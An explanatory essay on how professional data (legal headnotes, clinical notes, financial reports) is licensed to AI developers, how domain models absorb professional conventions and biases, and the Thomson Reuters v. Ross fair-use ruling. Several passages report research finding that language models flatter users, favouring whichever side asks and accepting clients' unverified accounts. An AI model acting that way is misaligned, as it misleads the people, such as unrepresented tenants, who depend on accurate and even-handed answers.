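# Exclusive Licensing of Professional Data and the Norms Specialised AI Models Learn From It

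## Professional data, specialised models and professional norms

Lawyers, doctors, tax advisers and financial analysts produce a lot of text at work, such as annotated court opinions, clinical notes, guidance on tax returns and reports on listed companies. A large body of text made by or for one of these fields is called a professional corpus. Publishers, hospitals and financial firms keep many of these collections behind subscriptions or privacy rules. Some of these organisations now license them to AI developers or use them to make domain models, which are language models built or further trained for one professional field. A domain model learns facts from this text, but it may also learn how the profession lays out a document and whose position the profession tends to treat as normal.

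Suppose someone asks a legal assistant to draft a lease clause on what rent is due when an office's air conditioning has been out for two weeks. Two lawyers could write different clauses without either making a mistake. One who usually acts for landlords might keep the full rent due while the landlord makes reasonable efforts at repair, while one who usually acts for tenants might cut the rent after a few days and let the tenant leave if the fault persists.

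Practical Law, a legal reference service owned by Thomson Reuters, sells lease templates that favour landlords and others that favour tenants. Its *Commercial Real Estate Leases Clause Comparison Toolkit* collects standard clauses of both kinds for comparison. One template office lease covers tenant rights such as a reduction in rent when services fail, while another includes comprehensive default remedies and a right for the landlord to relocate the tenant. A subscriber can use the label in a title such as *Retail Lease (Pro-Landlord Long Form)* to pick the version that suits the client. A model trained on the same templates may lose the link between the label and the clause. If it does, a user who doesn't mention a side will tend to get whichever version was more common in the training text.

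In a commercial negotiation, the other side's lawyer would probably object to a slanted draft, but many residential tenants have no lawyer. *Logical Lease Litigation* (Sehgal and Liu, 2025) cites an estimate that as many as 90% of American tenants facing eviction go to court without one. Its running example is a disabled tenant in a rent-stabilised flat in Albany, New York, whose landlord wants the flat for her own use and has no court ruling. The eviction is unlawful under the state rules that Sehgal and Liu coded by hand. ChatGPT and Gemini both got it wrong, and they failed on three of the ten cases in the test set. The test cannot establish that chatbots generally favour landlords, because it had only ten cases, some of them fictional, and the chatbots are now long out of date. It also doesn't trace the errors to training data. But a tenant without a lawyer would have had little chance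 of noticing such an error.

### Who writes the text, who owns it and whom it concerns

The same few incumbents, meaning established companies or institutions that control a professional corpus, appear in several fields. The two largest in law are Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw (court opinions and statutes with editorial notes) and Practical Law, and RELX, which owns LexisNexis. According to RELX's *Corporate Responsibility*, the LexisNexis legal and news database holds more than 207 billion documents and records and adds about 1.9 million legal documents daily. Tax advisers do research in Thomson Reuters's Checkpoint or in the CCH products of Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch company. Wolters Kluwer's *2025 Full-Year Report* (2026) lists healthcare, tax and accounting, financial compliance and law among the company's markets.

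Medicine has at least two kinds of corpus, the reference works and journals that publishers own and the clinical notes that hospitals hold. Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, which doctors consult at the bedside. RELX owns Elsevier, whose Scopus AI tool, according to RELX, draws on more than 30,000 journals from over 7,000 publishers. In finance the material is more scattered. Banks and brokers own their analysts' reports, and data vendors own archives of news and prices. Company filings are public, though a vendor may own a cleaned and indexed copy.

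These totals are a poor guide to what a model has learned. Thomson Reuters (2026) had used less than a tenth of its content to train its own model further, and had chosen that part for its measured effect on performance. The owner of an archive can therefore decide which part of it a model is trained on.

The owner of professional data is usually not its author. Kadish, a lawyer at the firm Ulmer & Berne, wrote *Retail Lease*, a practice note on shopping-centre leases that Practical Law publishes. Practical Law also employs more than 650 attorney-editors, who belong to the profession and work for the company. Judges write the opinions that legal publishers annotate, and doctors and nurses write the notes that hospitals store. The people whom a profession serves or whose affairs it records, such as tenants, patients and savers whose pension funds read analysts' reports, seldom write any of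 the text and almost never have a say in its licensing.

The interests of a profession, the owner of its data and the public can differ. A profession has reasons to protect both its standards and its fees. An owner has a product to sell, and Wolters Kluwer counts "trusted proprietary content" among the sources of its future growth in AI. The public mostly needs an answer that is correct and on the right side. Practitioners also disagree with one another, as the two sets of lease clauses show, so a company promising a model that works to professional standards has had to choose among them. In *From Startup Vision to AI Breakthrough*, Hron (2025), writing as Thomson Reuters's chief technology officer, names thousands of domain experts "who understand what good looks like" as one of three rare ingredients of professional AI. The company selects those experts from the profession.

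### Conventions, biases and duties

A convention is a form or classification that a profession habitually uses. A summary of a court case sets out the facts, the legal issue, the rule and the outcome. An analyst's report normally carries a recommendation and a target price. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026), the technical report on Thomson Reuters's model of the same name, gives the clinical case report as an example from medicine. A case report covers symptoms, test results, other illnesses, diagnosis, treatment and outcome, which relate to one another in known ways. Case reports don't state this structure because the doctors who write and read them already know it, but every sentence has a place in it. The structure is regular enough for software to make exercises from it, for instance by hiding the diagnosis and asking a model to work it out from the symptoms and tests.

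Conventions are the easiest thing for a model to learn, and to overlearn, because they are visible on the page. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a general Llama model of eight billion parameters with a version fine-tuned on medical text. Each model had to judge whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson would struggle with. The medical version was right 53.1% of the time and the general model 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In 367 of the 368 cases where the medical version was wrong and the general model right, the medical version had labelled an ordinary word as jargon. This is one small model on one task, but it had apparently learned that words in clinical notes are technical. That is a fair rule for doctors but a bad one for explaining a record to a patient.

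A bias is a systematic tilt in records or answers towards or against some people, parties or conclusions. It shows only across many texts. A lawyer who drafts a lease to favour a landlord is doing honest work for a client, but a corpus made up mostly of such leases is biased if they aren't labelled as pro-landlord. Eviction files are likely to tilt the same way if landlords' lawyers draft the filings and most tenants have no lawyer to draft a reply. A hospital's notes would be biased if staff wrote "claims to be in pain" about some groups of patients and "is in pain" about others with the same complaint. Brokers' analysts have long issued far more "buy" than "sell" recommendations, which a reader could not discover from one report.

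Some bias in a model's answers comes from favouring the user rather than from the records it learned from. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with counterbalanced scenarios and found that both largely favoured the user's side. Instructions to ignore what they knew about the user did not reliably help. The two kinds of bias look alike in a single conversation, so telling them apart requires presenting the same dispute from both sides. A model that flatters users will give the landlord and the tenant opposite answers that please each of them, while a model that has absorbed a bias from landlords' paperwork will give both the landlord's answer.

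Professional norms include both conventions and duties. A duty is an obligation that a professional owes to a client, a patient, a court or the public. Lawyers must keep their clients' confidences and give them independent advice. Doctors must obtain consent before they treat. Investment advisers in the United States must put the client's interests ahead of their own. Duties bind people, who can lose a licence or be sued for breaking them. A corpus contains only descriptions of duties, so a model trained on a thousand articles about confidentiality can explain the rule well and still repeat what a user told it in confidence. Much dutiful conduct also leaves no text behind, such as asking an awkward question in a first interview or turning away a client.

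*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle legal consultations. For the test, 25 legal experts wrote two versions of each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one as the client believes it happened and one as the court found it. The model being tested interviews a simulated client, who knows only the first version, for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo. A panel of other models scores both against the experts' criteria. One model, GLM-5.1, scored 0.766 out of 1 for covering the relevant facts but only 0.360 for asking the follow-up and verification questions that the experts wanted. Models also tended to accept the client's unverified story and build a favourable legal analysis on it.

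The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 on legal reasoning. LegalOne-8B, a legal domain model, scored lowest at 0.076, though its small size may explain much of that. The criteria are specific to each case and do not come from a code of conduct, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well models meet the duty of independent judgement. Still, one would expect this weakness if models learn mainly from finished documents, because a finished memo rarely records the questions that went into it.

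### Four points of entry

Developers of domain models usually build on an existing model. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (Matarazzo and Torlone, 2025) describes the usual pattern, in which a model learns first from a large, broad body of text and then from a smaller set suited to its task. The first stage, often followed by some general training in conversation, produces the base model. Developers can then add professional material at four points, and Thomson uses all four.

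**Continued pre-training** is more of the first kind of learning on new text. The model reads professional documents and adjusts its parameters to predict each next word better. Nobody tells it which documents are good, so it learns whichever patterns are frequent. If the words "interruption of services" usually precede a promise that the rent stays due, the model learns to predict that promise. It can learn both conventions and biases this way without anyone intending it. The training text can also include material that practitioners didn't write. In the mixture that Chen and colleagues used, about a third was proprietary documents, another third was machine-generated rewrites of those documents, and the rest was general material to stop the model forgetting its other skills.

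In **preference training**, the model is given two answers to one question, with one marked as better, and learns to favour the better kind. For the lease, the answers could be the landlord's clause and the tenant's clause, and the model would learn to favour whichever side was marked as better. The mark can come from a human expert or from another model. For part of the data used by Chen and colleagues, software wrote a question that a document could answer, several models tried to answer it, and a judge model with access to the document chose the best answer. No practitioner took part at that stage, though the judge used a practitioner's text as the reference answer.

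**Reinforcement learning against a rubric** replaces the single mark with a written list of criteria. The model produces several answers, a judge (usually another model) scores each one against the list, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A rubric can include almost anything that someone can put into words. The instructions for writing medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls, and allow for empathy and patient-centredness as well as factual correctness. This makes rubrics better suited than raw text to teaching something like a duty, since training can at least reward the behaviour that the duty requires.

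This appeals to developers because a little expert time can guide a lot of training. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the asset manager Vanguard train a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search finds the right documents. Experts graded roughly 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, which a judge model applied during training on about 79,000 questions. These were general questions from a public dataset, not from Vanguard's own files, so the experiment shows more about the method than about finance. Training on a financial corpus would rely on the same small share of expert-graded examples, however, and whatever a few experts overlooked in those 100 would go uncorrected in all the rest.

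The accuracy of judge models depends a good deal on who writes the criteria they apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a benchmark on which judge models became about 27% more accurate when human experts' criteria replaced machine-written ones. Public collections of expert-written criteria exist, including *PRBench* (2025), a large set for law and finance.

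Many developers also train the model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and these answers can include professional material. Chen and colleagues skipped it as a separate stage because it made their model forget. A habit can start at this stage, though someone who looked only at the finished model might well blame the preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often SmolLM3, a small general model, validated the user in reply to open-ended questions at different stages of its training. The rate was 18.9% before supervised fine-tuning and 80.9% after it, and preference training then lowered it slightly, to 75.6%.

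**Retrieval** leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The system searches a library for passages relevant to a question, and the model answers from them. UpToDate Expert AI works this way, and BriefGlance's *Wolters Kluwer Bets Big on AI Amid Strong Growth and New Leadership* describes it as relying exclusively on UpToDate's own clinical content. The answer depends on what the library contains and what the search ranks first. A general model with no legal training will draft a clause that favours the landlord if the search ranks a landlord's template first.

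Owners disagree that retrieval is enough. Thomson Reuters maintains that training on its content, with expert help, brings gains that access to the content alone does not, though it has a commercial interest in this claim because it has both content and expertise to sell. Retrieved text is also easier to withdraw than text used in training. A developer who loses the right to search a library can disconnect it, and the model stops receiving its passages from the next question onwards. The effects of text the model has already trained on are harder to remove because they are spread through its parameters.

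## How access to professional data becomes exclusive

Owners of professional data have several ways to control who can use it, and each excludes different people from different uses. For example, a company might have the right to quote a medical journal in its chatbot's answers but not to train on the articles. A rival might have neither right, and a researcher who subscribes to the chatbot might have no right to test it systematically. Whether access is exclusive therefore depends on who else wants the text and what they want to do with it.

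### Owning, licensing and refusing

A data owner that trains its own model needs no contract to get exclusive access. Thomson Reuters built its model Thomson this way. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, did the same in 2023 with BloombergGPT, a model of 50 billion parameters. About half the training text came from Bloomberg's collection of financial documents. Bloomberg published a paper about the model but released neither the model nor the collection, so rivals could not train on the text or retrieve from it, and outsiders could not test the model. When an owner sells its model as a product, customers can at least test it by asking it questions.

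Much of a clinical note is fact, which copyright does not protect, so a hospital's control over its notes comes mostly from holding them and from privacy law. Once the identifying details are removed, American law lets a hospital share records without asking each patient, and the hospital chooses who receives them.

In an exclusive licence, the owner promises one licensee that nobody else will get the same right. American copyright law treats this as a transfer of ownership, so the owner has to sign a written document and the licensee can sue infringers itself. The promise can be limited to a particular use and period. For example, a journal could give one company a two-year exclusive right to train a diagnostic model on its articles and still let ten others search them.

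Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, made a much broader deal with a start-up called Paige.AI. ProPublica and The New York Times reported in 2018 that it gave the company exclusive use of the hospital's archive of 25 million tissue slides and decades of its pathologists' work. The hospital and some of its leaders held stakes in the company, and some of the pathologists objected. Other developers could not train models on these pathologists' diagnoses and had to find another hospital to work with.

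A non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to sell the same right again, but the price can still exclude most developers. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million for non-exclusive access to its content. Any developer could ask for the same terms, but a university group or a small start-up could hardly afford the fee and would probably have to train on public text instead.

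An owner can also refuse to license its data to anyone, or license it only to some applicants. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* recounts Thomson Reuters's argument that Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, got Westlaw content through a contractor after Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence. Publishers have also refused to let law firms use content in their own AI tools, even though the firms pay for their lawyers to read it. These firms cannot train on the content or connect it to their own systems, which gives them a reason to buy the publisher's assistant.

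Subscription contracts can rule out AI use even of text that nobody owns. Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in the court opinions on Westlaw, but it can make subscribers promise not to feed them to an AI system. American courts disagree about how far such promises hold. In 1996 a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, which copyright did not protect. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics, because copyright law had displaced the claim. In any case a contract binds only the people who accept it. A developer who collects the same opinions from the courts' own websites owes the publisher nothing. (Some contracts also ban testing, which is more of a problem for auditors than for rivals.)

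Unlike a contract, copyright binds people who have signed nothing. The case against Ross concerned how far copyright restricts AI training.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. Its search engine took a legal question in plain language and returned passages from about ten million court opinions. To teach the system which passages answer which questions, Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, whose writers based many of their practice questions on Westlaw headnotes. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one point of law, placed above the opinion on Westlaw and linked to the passage it summarises. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and Ross shut down early the next year, but the litigation continued.

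On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for a three-judge panel that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. This was the first ruling by an American appeals court on fair use in AI training.

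The decision covers 2,243 headnotes for which the trial judge, after comparing the texts, found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. They came from a batch of 2,830 that Ross's own expert had identified as close in wording to the practice questions and significantly different from the opinions. The panel did not rule on Westlaw's Key Number System, an index of legal topics, because Ross never argued that it was unoriginal.

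#### Why the headnotes are protected

Copyright covers only original expression, though the threshold is low. Ross argued that headnotes were too close to the opinions to meet it. Westlaw's guidelines tell editors to generally follow the court's language and to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, but the judges gave more weight to the choices the guidelines leave open. An editor has to decide which point of law to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to word the headnote so that someone who hasn't read the opinion can understand it. According to the passages quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), those decisions showed the minimal "creative spark" that the law requires.

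The judges did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a court's words exactly would qualify, because none of the 2,243 did so. The judge's words therefore remain public, but the publisher owns its editors' account of which points matter and how to phrase them. That account also contains much of the profession's habit of classification.

#### Why the copying was not fair

American courts weigh four factors in deciding whether copying without permission is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. The purpose of the use mattered most here. Ross pointed out that it had used the headnotes only for training and that its customers saw only passages from public judicial opinions. The judges accepted that this "intermediate step" arguably made the use slightly different. But Ross had used the headnotes to build a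 tool that helps lawyers find relevant law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for, and the judges called the use "minimally transformative" at best.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why the two groups of earlier cases Ross relied on did not help it. Google had won the right to scan whole libraries, but for a search tool that served a different purpose from reading and could send readers to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. In the software cases, courts had allowed copying that programmers needed in order to reach unprotected functions or make programs work together. Ross's contractors could have written questions from ten million free opinions, but Ross used headnotes because that was easier, and the judges wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

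The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the amount taken, Ross argued that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be around 22,000, about ten times the number in the ruling. The judges treated each headnote as a complete work and found that Ross had taken more than it needed, because the judicial opinions were freely available.

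The market factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross's advertisements compared the two products, its prices were "in line with" Westlaw's, and some law firms had switched. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross conceded at the June hearing that "at some level" the products were the same to a user.

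Thomson Reuters had also argued that Ross harmed a separate market for licences to train AI on copyrighted text. This argument matters more for the future of licensing than the one about lost customers, and it is harder to assess. Fair use requires no licence, so counting lost licence fees as harm can assume that the use was unfair, which is the point in dispute. Thomson Reuters denied that this reasoning was circular, but the argument is at least awkward for a company that had refused to license its headnotes to Ross.

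Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for what its contractor LegalEase copied, so the judges didn't have to rule on that point. Still, a developer that buys training examples now has good reason to ask which sources the writers used.

The ruling leaves the judicial opinions free for anyone to train on or retrieve from. A rival can pay its own lawyers to read them and write questions or a competing set of headnotes. But, at least in the Third Circuit's territory, it can't avoid that expense by copying Westlaw's headnotes to build a substitute for Westlaw. The extra cost may be trivial for a large AI company, but it could determine whether a company of Ross's size can build the product at all.

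### The same court on building standards

Ross had some reason to hope for a different result. On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit had ruled in a dispute between the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), which writes technical standards, and UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building codes. UpCodes had posted, without permission, some ASTM standards that governments had adopted into those codes. ASTM asked for an order to take them down while the case continued, but the trial court refused and the Third Circuit upheld the refusal. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, the Third Circuit held that UpCodes was likely to succeed in its fair use defence and that three of the four fair use factors favoured it.

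On 27 April, the Third Circuit panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) ordered the parties to explain within 14 days, in at most seven pages, what effect the UpCodes decision had on the appeal.

UpCodes will probably win although it published whole standards word for word, while Ross lost although it never showed anyone a headnote. The results differ partly because people have to obey a standard once a government has made it part of the law, and UpCodes copied the standards to tell people what the law is. A headnote has no legal force, and the opinion it describes is available without it. The evidence also differed, since ASTM had not proved that UpCodes was taking its customers, whereas Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw. UpCodes has won only a preliminary round, so a fuller record could still change the outcome.

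In other professions, a developer's argument for copying a text is probably stronger if the text binds people than if it explains binding texts. For example, the argument is better for an accounting standard that a statute adopts than for a tax publisher's guide to that standard. Such guides account for much of the value of a professional corpus.

### The reaction, and the next appeal

Authors Alliance, a non-profit that promotes wide access to authors' work, supported Ross in the appeal. In the group's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), its executive director, Dave Hansen, objects that the judges got the merger doctrine wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect a statement if there are only a few ways to express its idea, because owning the words would then amount to owning the idea. The doctrine seems to fit headnotes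 well. A headnote has to state one point of law accurately, briefly and in language close to the court's, so two careful editors might well write nearly the same sentence.

The best evidence against the merger objection is that LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, writes its own headnotes. LexisNexis also filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters. Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in 'Thomson Reuters v. Ross' Case Urge Application of Established* reports the brief's argument that the two companies are "ardent competitors" and that fair competition in writing headnotes is possible. But this shows only that rivals can usually find other words for the same point of law. The objection is stronger for very simple points, which there may be hardly any other way to word.

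The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the opposite view. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads the ruling as a warning to companies whose models write text. The judges' reasoning about purpose seems to apply to those companies, since training was an intermediate step for them too. But the panel stressed that Ross's system generated nothing, and described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case. A general chatbot also competes much less directly with any one book or database than Ross did with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test almost immediately how far the reasoning extends.

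Domain models are closer to the facts of Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence than general chatbots are. A developer that trained a legal assistant on Westlaw's headnotes without permission, then sold it to lawyers as a substitute for Westlaw, would repeat most of what Ross did. The developer might be liable even though the assistant wrote its own sentences.

Ross asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ross's lawyers now plan to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Supreme Court accepts only a small fraction of such requests, and the panel's ruling stands unless the Court takes the case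 and reverses.

### What the deals grant

Most developers would rather license data than risk a lawsuit that could last six years, and several have signed agreements. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' clinical questions, announced a content agreement with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). In June 2025 it announced another with the JAMA Network, which publishes the American Medical Association's journals. Both announcements said the journals' content would inform the chatbot's answers, which suggests that the chatbot retrieves the content when it responds to a question. The companies did not publish the price or the contracts, so it isn't publicly known whether either agreement also allows training.

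OpenEvidence's agreements with the publishers of the two best-known American medical journals did not stop those publishers from dealing with another medical AI company. In April 2026, both made agreements with Abridge, whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded visits. OpenEvidence could still have a narrower kind of exclusivity, for instance over chatbots that answer clinical questions, but the terms that would settle this are unpublished. A start-up with no agreement can use abstracts and open-access papers, but not the full text of subscription articles.

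In June 2025, LexisNexis and Harvey, a start-up that sells an AI assistant to law firms, announced an alliance. Harvey's users could ask questions and get answers based on LexisNexis's American case law and statutes, with citations checked against Shepard's, the LexisNexis service that tracks whether a case is still good law. LexisNexis supplied both the content and the AI that produced the answers. Retrieving content through LexisNexis's system gave Harvey much less than a copy of the database to train on would have. The announcement covered primary law but left out most of the treatises and practice guides in which LexisNexis's editors and authors explain that law. LexisNexis continued to sell its own assistant, so Harvey did not have sole use of the content. The companies did not publish the price or length of the agreement.

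The alliance also shows how selective access can be. The venture capital arm of RELX, LexisNexis's parent, had invested in Harvey a few months earlier. A data owner that chooses which start-up to supply and holds a share in it gains whether customers choose its own product or the start-up's. Other start-ups with similar products have no right to the same terms.

In finance, data owners have mostly sold the same access to many buyers. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial firms in July 2025 with connections to data from S&P Global, FactSet, Morningstar and others. Later that year, the London Stock Exchange Group made its data available through products from Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. A bank generally needs its own data subscription to use such a connection, and people without one are shut out, much as they were before AI. The connection lets AI products retrieve the data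 but gives the AI company no general right to train on it.

Health records come closer to real exclusivity, as the Paige.AI deal did. A group of American health systems set up Truveta, which pools their patient records after removing identifying details. Truveta trained its own language model on clinical notes to put the records into a consistent form. It sells researchers access to study the results, which is different from letting them take a copy to train a competing model.

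Of these arrangements, only Paige.AI's is explicitly exclusive. More often, exclusivity comes from the rights that owners withhold. They have licensed retrieval fairly widely but have mostly kept the right to train on the best editorial material.

### Competition and the cost of making the text

The competition argument against exclusive access is strongest where the owner also sells AI. Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer each own content that a rival assistant would need, and each sells its own assistant. Any of them can raise a rival's costs by refusing a licence or by charging more than it charges its own product team. A group of newer legal research companies, filing as the Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), supported Ross in the appeal, and Ross warned of a "monopoly in the law".

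Exclusive licensing does harm beyond raising prices. If only one company can train on a set of lease templates, it alone decides how to grade the resulting drafts. If others could train on the same templates, one of them might hire tenants' lawyers as graders, and users could compare the two products. Without that comparison, users can easily mistake a bias in the only available model for the normal way to write a lease.

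Competition law offers rivals limited help. In the United States, even a dominant company is free to choose its customers, with narrow exceptions. European law goes a little further. Under a 2004 ruling by the EU's highest court, refusing a licence can be unlawful if the material is indispensable and the refusal blocks a new product that customers want, has no objective justification and shuts out all competition in a market. The case concerned a map of 1,860 areas that the company IMS Health used to report German drug sales. A rival that wants Westlaw's headnotes would struggle to show that they are indispensable, because LexisNexis operates without them.

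Publishers reply that the text would not exist without the right to exclude others from using it. According to the Copyright Alliance's summary, LexisNexis's brief warned that publishers would stop writing headnotes if competitors could copy them freely, which would hurt courts, small practices, legal aid organisations and people without lawyers, among others. The argument is sound but incomplete. Editors' salaries are a continuing cost, and a competitor that copied the editors' work without paying for it could always charge less.

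The need to recover costs justifies payment more clearly than exclusivity. A publisher that licenses its headnotes to five developers also recovers costs, possibly more than it would from one exclusive licence. The cost argument also fits some kinds of professional text much better than others. A headnote exists because Thomson Reuters paid someone to write it for sale. A doctor writes a clinical note to look after a patient, and would write it whether or not the hospital could license it. Medical journals fall in between, since they pay for editing and organising peer review but generally don't pay the researchers who write the articles.

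The legal scholar Fagan has proposed a standard non-exclusive licence as a compromise, to serve as a fallback. Owners would be paid and rivals would get access, without a new negotiation for each developer. The terms would be difficult to set. A licence that covered only retrieval would preserve the owners' advantage in training. One that covered training would need a price for text that a developer can't easily give back once a model has trained on it. A licence that didn't cover testing would do little to help outsiders check the resulting models.

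In 1996, when Thomson bought West, the American legal publisher that owned Westlaw, the Justice Department made it offer rivals a paid licence to West's page numbers, which lawyers needed to cite cases. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that a competitor could use the page numbers without infringing West's copyright, so rivals had much less reason to pay.

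## How record-keeping conventions turn into training examples

A developer with access to a professional corpus still has to turn much of it into training examples. Documents can go into continued pre-training largely unchanged, but most other methods need a question with a good answer, and often a worse answer for comparison. Paying professionals to write thousands of these is expensive, so developers look for pairs that a profession has already made in its ordinary work, as when an editor links a summary to a passage or a hospital files a patient's notes under a diagnosis code. The people who made the pairs had other purposes, and a model trained on the pairs can pick up their habits along with the content.

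The copyright case that Ross Intelligence lost to Thomson Reuters produced a detailed public account of how record-keeping conventions became training examples for Ross's search engine. Developers still make training examples in much the same way, though that search engine is old technology.

### From headnote to search ranking

Westlaw's editors write headnotes according to guidelines that Montgomery-Reeves quotes in the appeal ruling. A headnote states either a point of law "in the abstract" or the result the law requires on the facts of the case. The guidelines distinguish headnotes from statements of fact and from the reasoning behind the point. Editors must keep each headnote short and self-contained, with only the essential facts.

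These rules suit a lawyer who must get through dozens of opinions quickly, but they leave a lot out. At oral argument, transcribed in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), Ross's lawyer described one headnote as little more than a copy of the opinion. Judge Bove replied that the editor had condensed three sentences from a paragraph, removed the citations and decided what was "salient". That headnote was one of ten for a five-page opinion.

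Ross's contractor LegalEase turned headnotes like this one into training memos, about 25,000 in all. The process had five steps:

1. An editor at Westlaw chose a point of law from an opinion, wrote the headnote and linked it to a passage.
2. A writer at LegalEase or its subcontractor turned the headnote into a question.
3. The writer collected four to six passages from court opinions and graded each one as great (it answered the question completely), good (mostly), topical (somewhat) or irrelevant (not at all). Every memo needed at least one passage of each grade.
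4. Ross's software described each question and passage with 27 numerical measurements, including how the two related, and trained a ranking model to reproduce the grades.
5. When a customer asked a question, a keyword search found candidate passages, and the model put them in order.

The real questions are under seal, so the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2025), made up an example from a well-known Supreme Court decision. The Supreme Court had written that "original" means only that the author created the work independently and that it has at least some minimal degree of creativity. Bibas's headnote defines originality as independent creation and some minimal degree of creativity, and his question is whether originality means that. Both omit the word "only", which showed how low the bar is.

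The question also contains its own answer. Ross wanted questions "that a lawyer would ask", according to Bibas's earlier 2023 opinion, and headnotes were a quick source of them. A photographer who finds her picture on someone else's website would more likely ask whether she can sue.

The grades reflected more of the editors' judgement than the wording did. The passages that writers graded "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. An editor had picked the linked passage to go with a point the editor considered important. In the memo, that passage became the right answer to a question, and the grades were the model's only definition of a right answer.

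Suppose an opinion concerns the rent for an office without working air conditioning. It states the general rule that a tenant must keep paying, and two pages later explains why this tenant, whose staff had fallen ill in the heat, could stop. An editor might write a headnote for the rule and link it to the first passage. Without a headnote of its own, the explanation would be unlikely to become a "great" answer, and it might appear in the memo as only "topical".

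A single choice like this makes almost no difference, because a ranking model learns what the great passages have in common rather than storing a list of them. But the guidelines steer every editor towards points of law and away from facts and reasoning. Over thousands of memos, a model could learn to rank a clear statement of a general rule above a passage about someone in the user's position. This is an inference from how the memos were put together, because the litigation was about copying, not the quality of Ross's rankings.

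Ross's validation would probably not have caught such a bias. Its lawyer told Bibas that Ross used 80% of the memos for training and kept 20% to check the model. That 20% came from the same writers and the same kind of headnotes, so a model that agreed with Westlaw's editors would have scored well even if the editors had not picked the most useful passages.

Ross's lawyer argued instead that the core of each memo was the graded answers, including the bad ones ("You need that wrong answer"). This argument has some force, because LegalEase's writers did add their own judgements when they graded the passages. The lawyer also said that Ross had taught its model "how to think like a lawyer" from a tiny fraction of Westlaw's headnotes, and that the model could then answer any sort of legal question. But if such a small sample could teach a model to connect questions with opinions in every area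 of law, the model could also apply the sample's conventions in all of them.

Ross showed its customers only quotations from judges, so an outsider searching the results for Westlaw's wording would have found none of it. Westlaw's editors influenced which quotations came first.

### Filing cases under topics

Each headnote also has a key number, which places it in West's Key Number System. A lawyer who clicks on the number gets a list of other cases that make the same legal point, even if the judges used different words. This makes the index useful, but the index also determines in advance which cases count as being about the same thing. As Bibas observed, Thomson Reuters chose one of many logical ways to organise legal topics.

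Thomson Reuters says that its employees make creative decisions to keep the index up to date, while Ross says that a rote computer program makes most of the decisions and that the main topics follow the courses taught at law school. Either way, the index reflects a professional convention, since law school courses are themselves a traditional way of dividing up the law.

A developer can use such an index directly as a set of labels. LegalEase sent Ross a list of 91 topics from the Key Number System, and Ross considered them when it drew up 38 topics of its own for an experimental classifier. Ross later abandoned the experiment.

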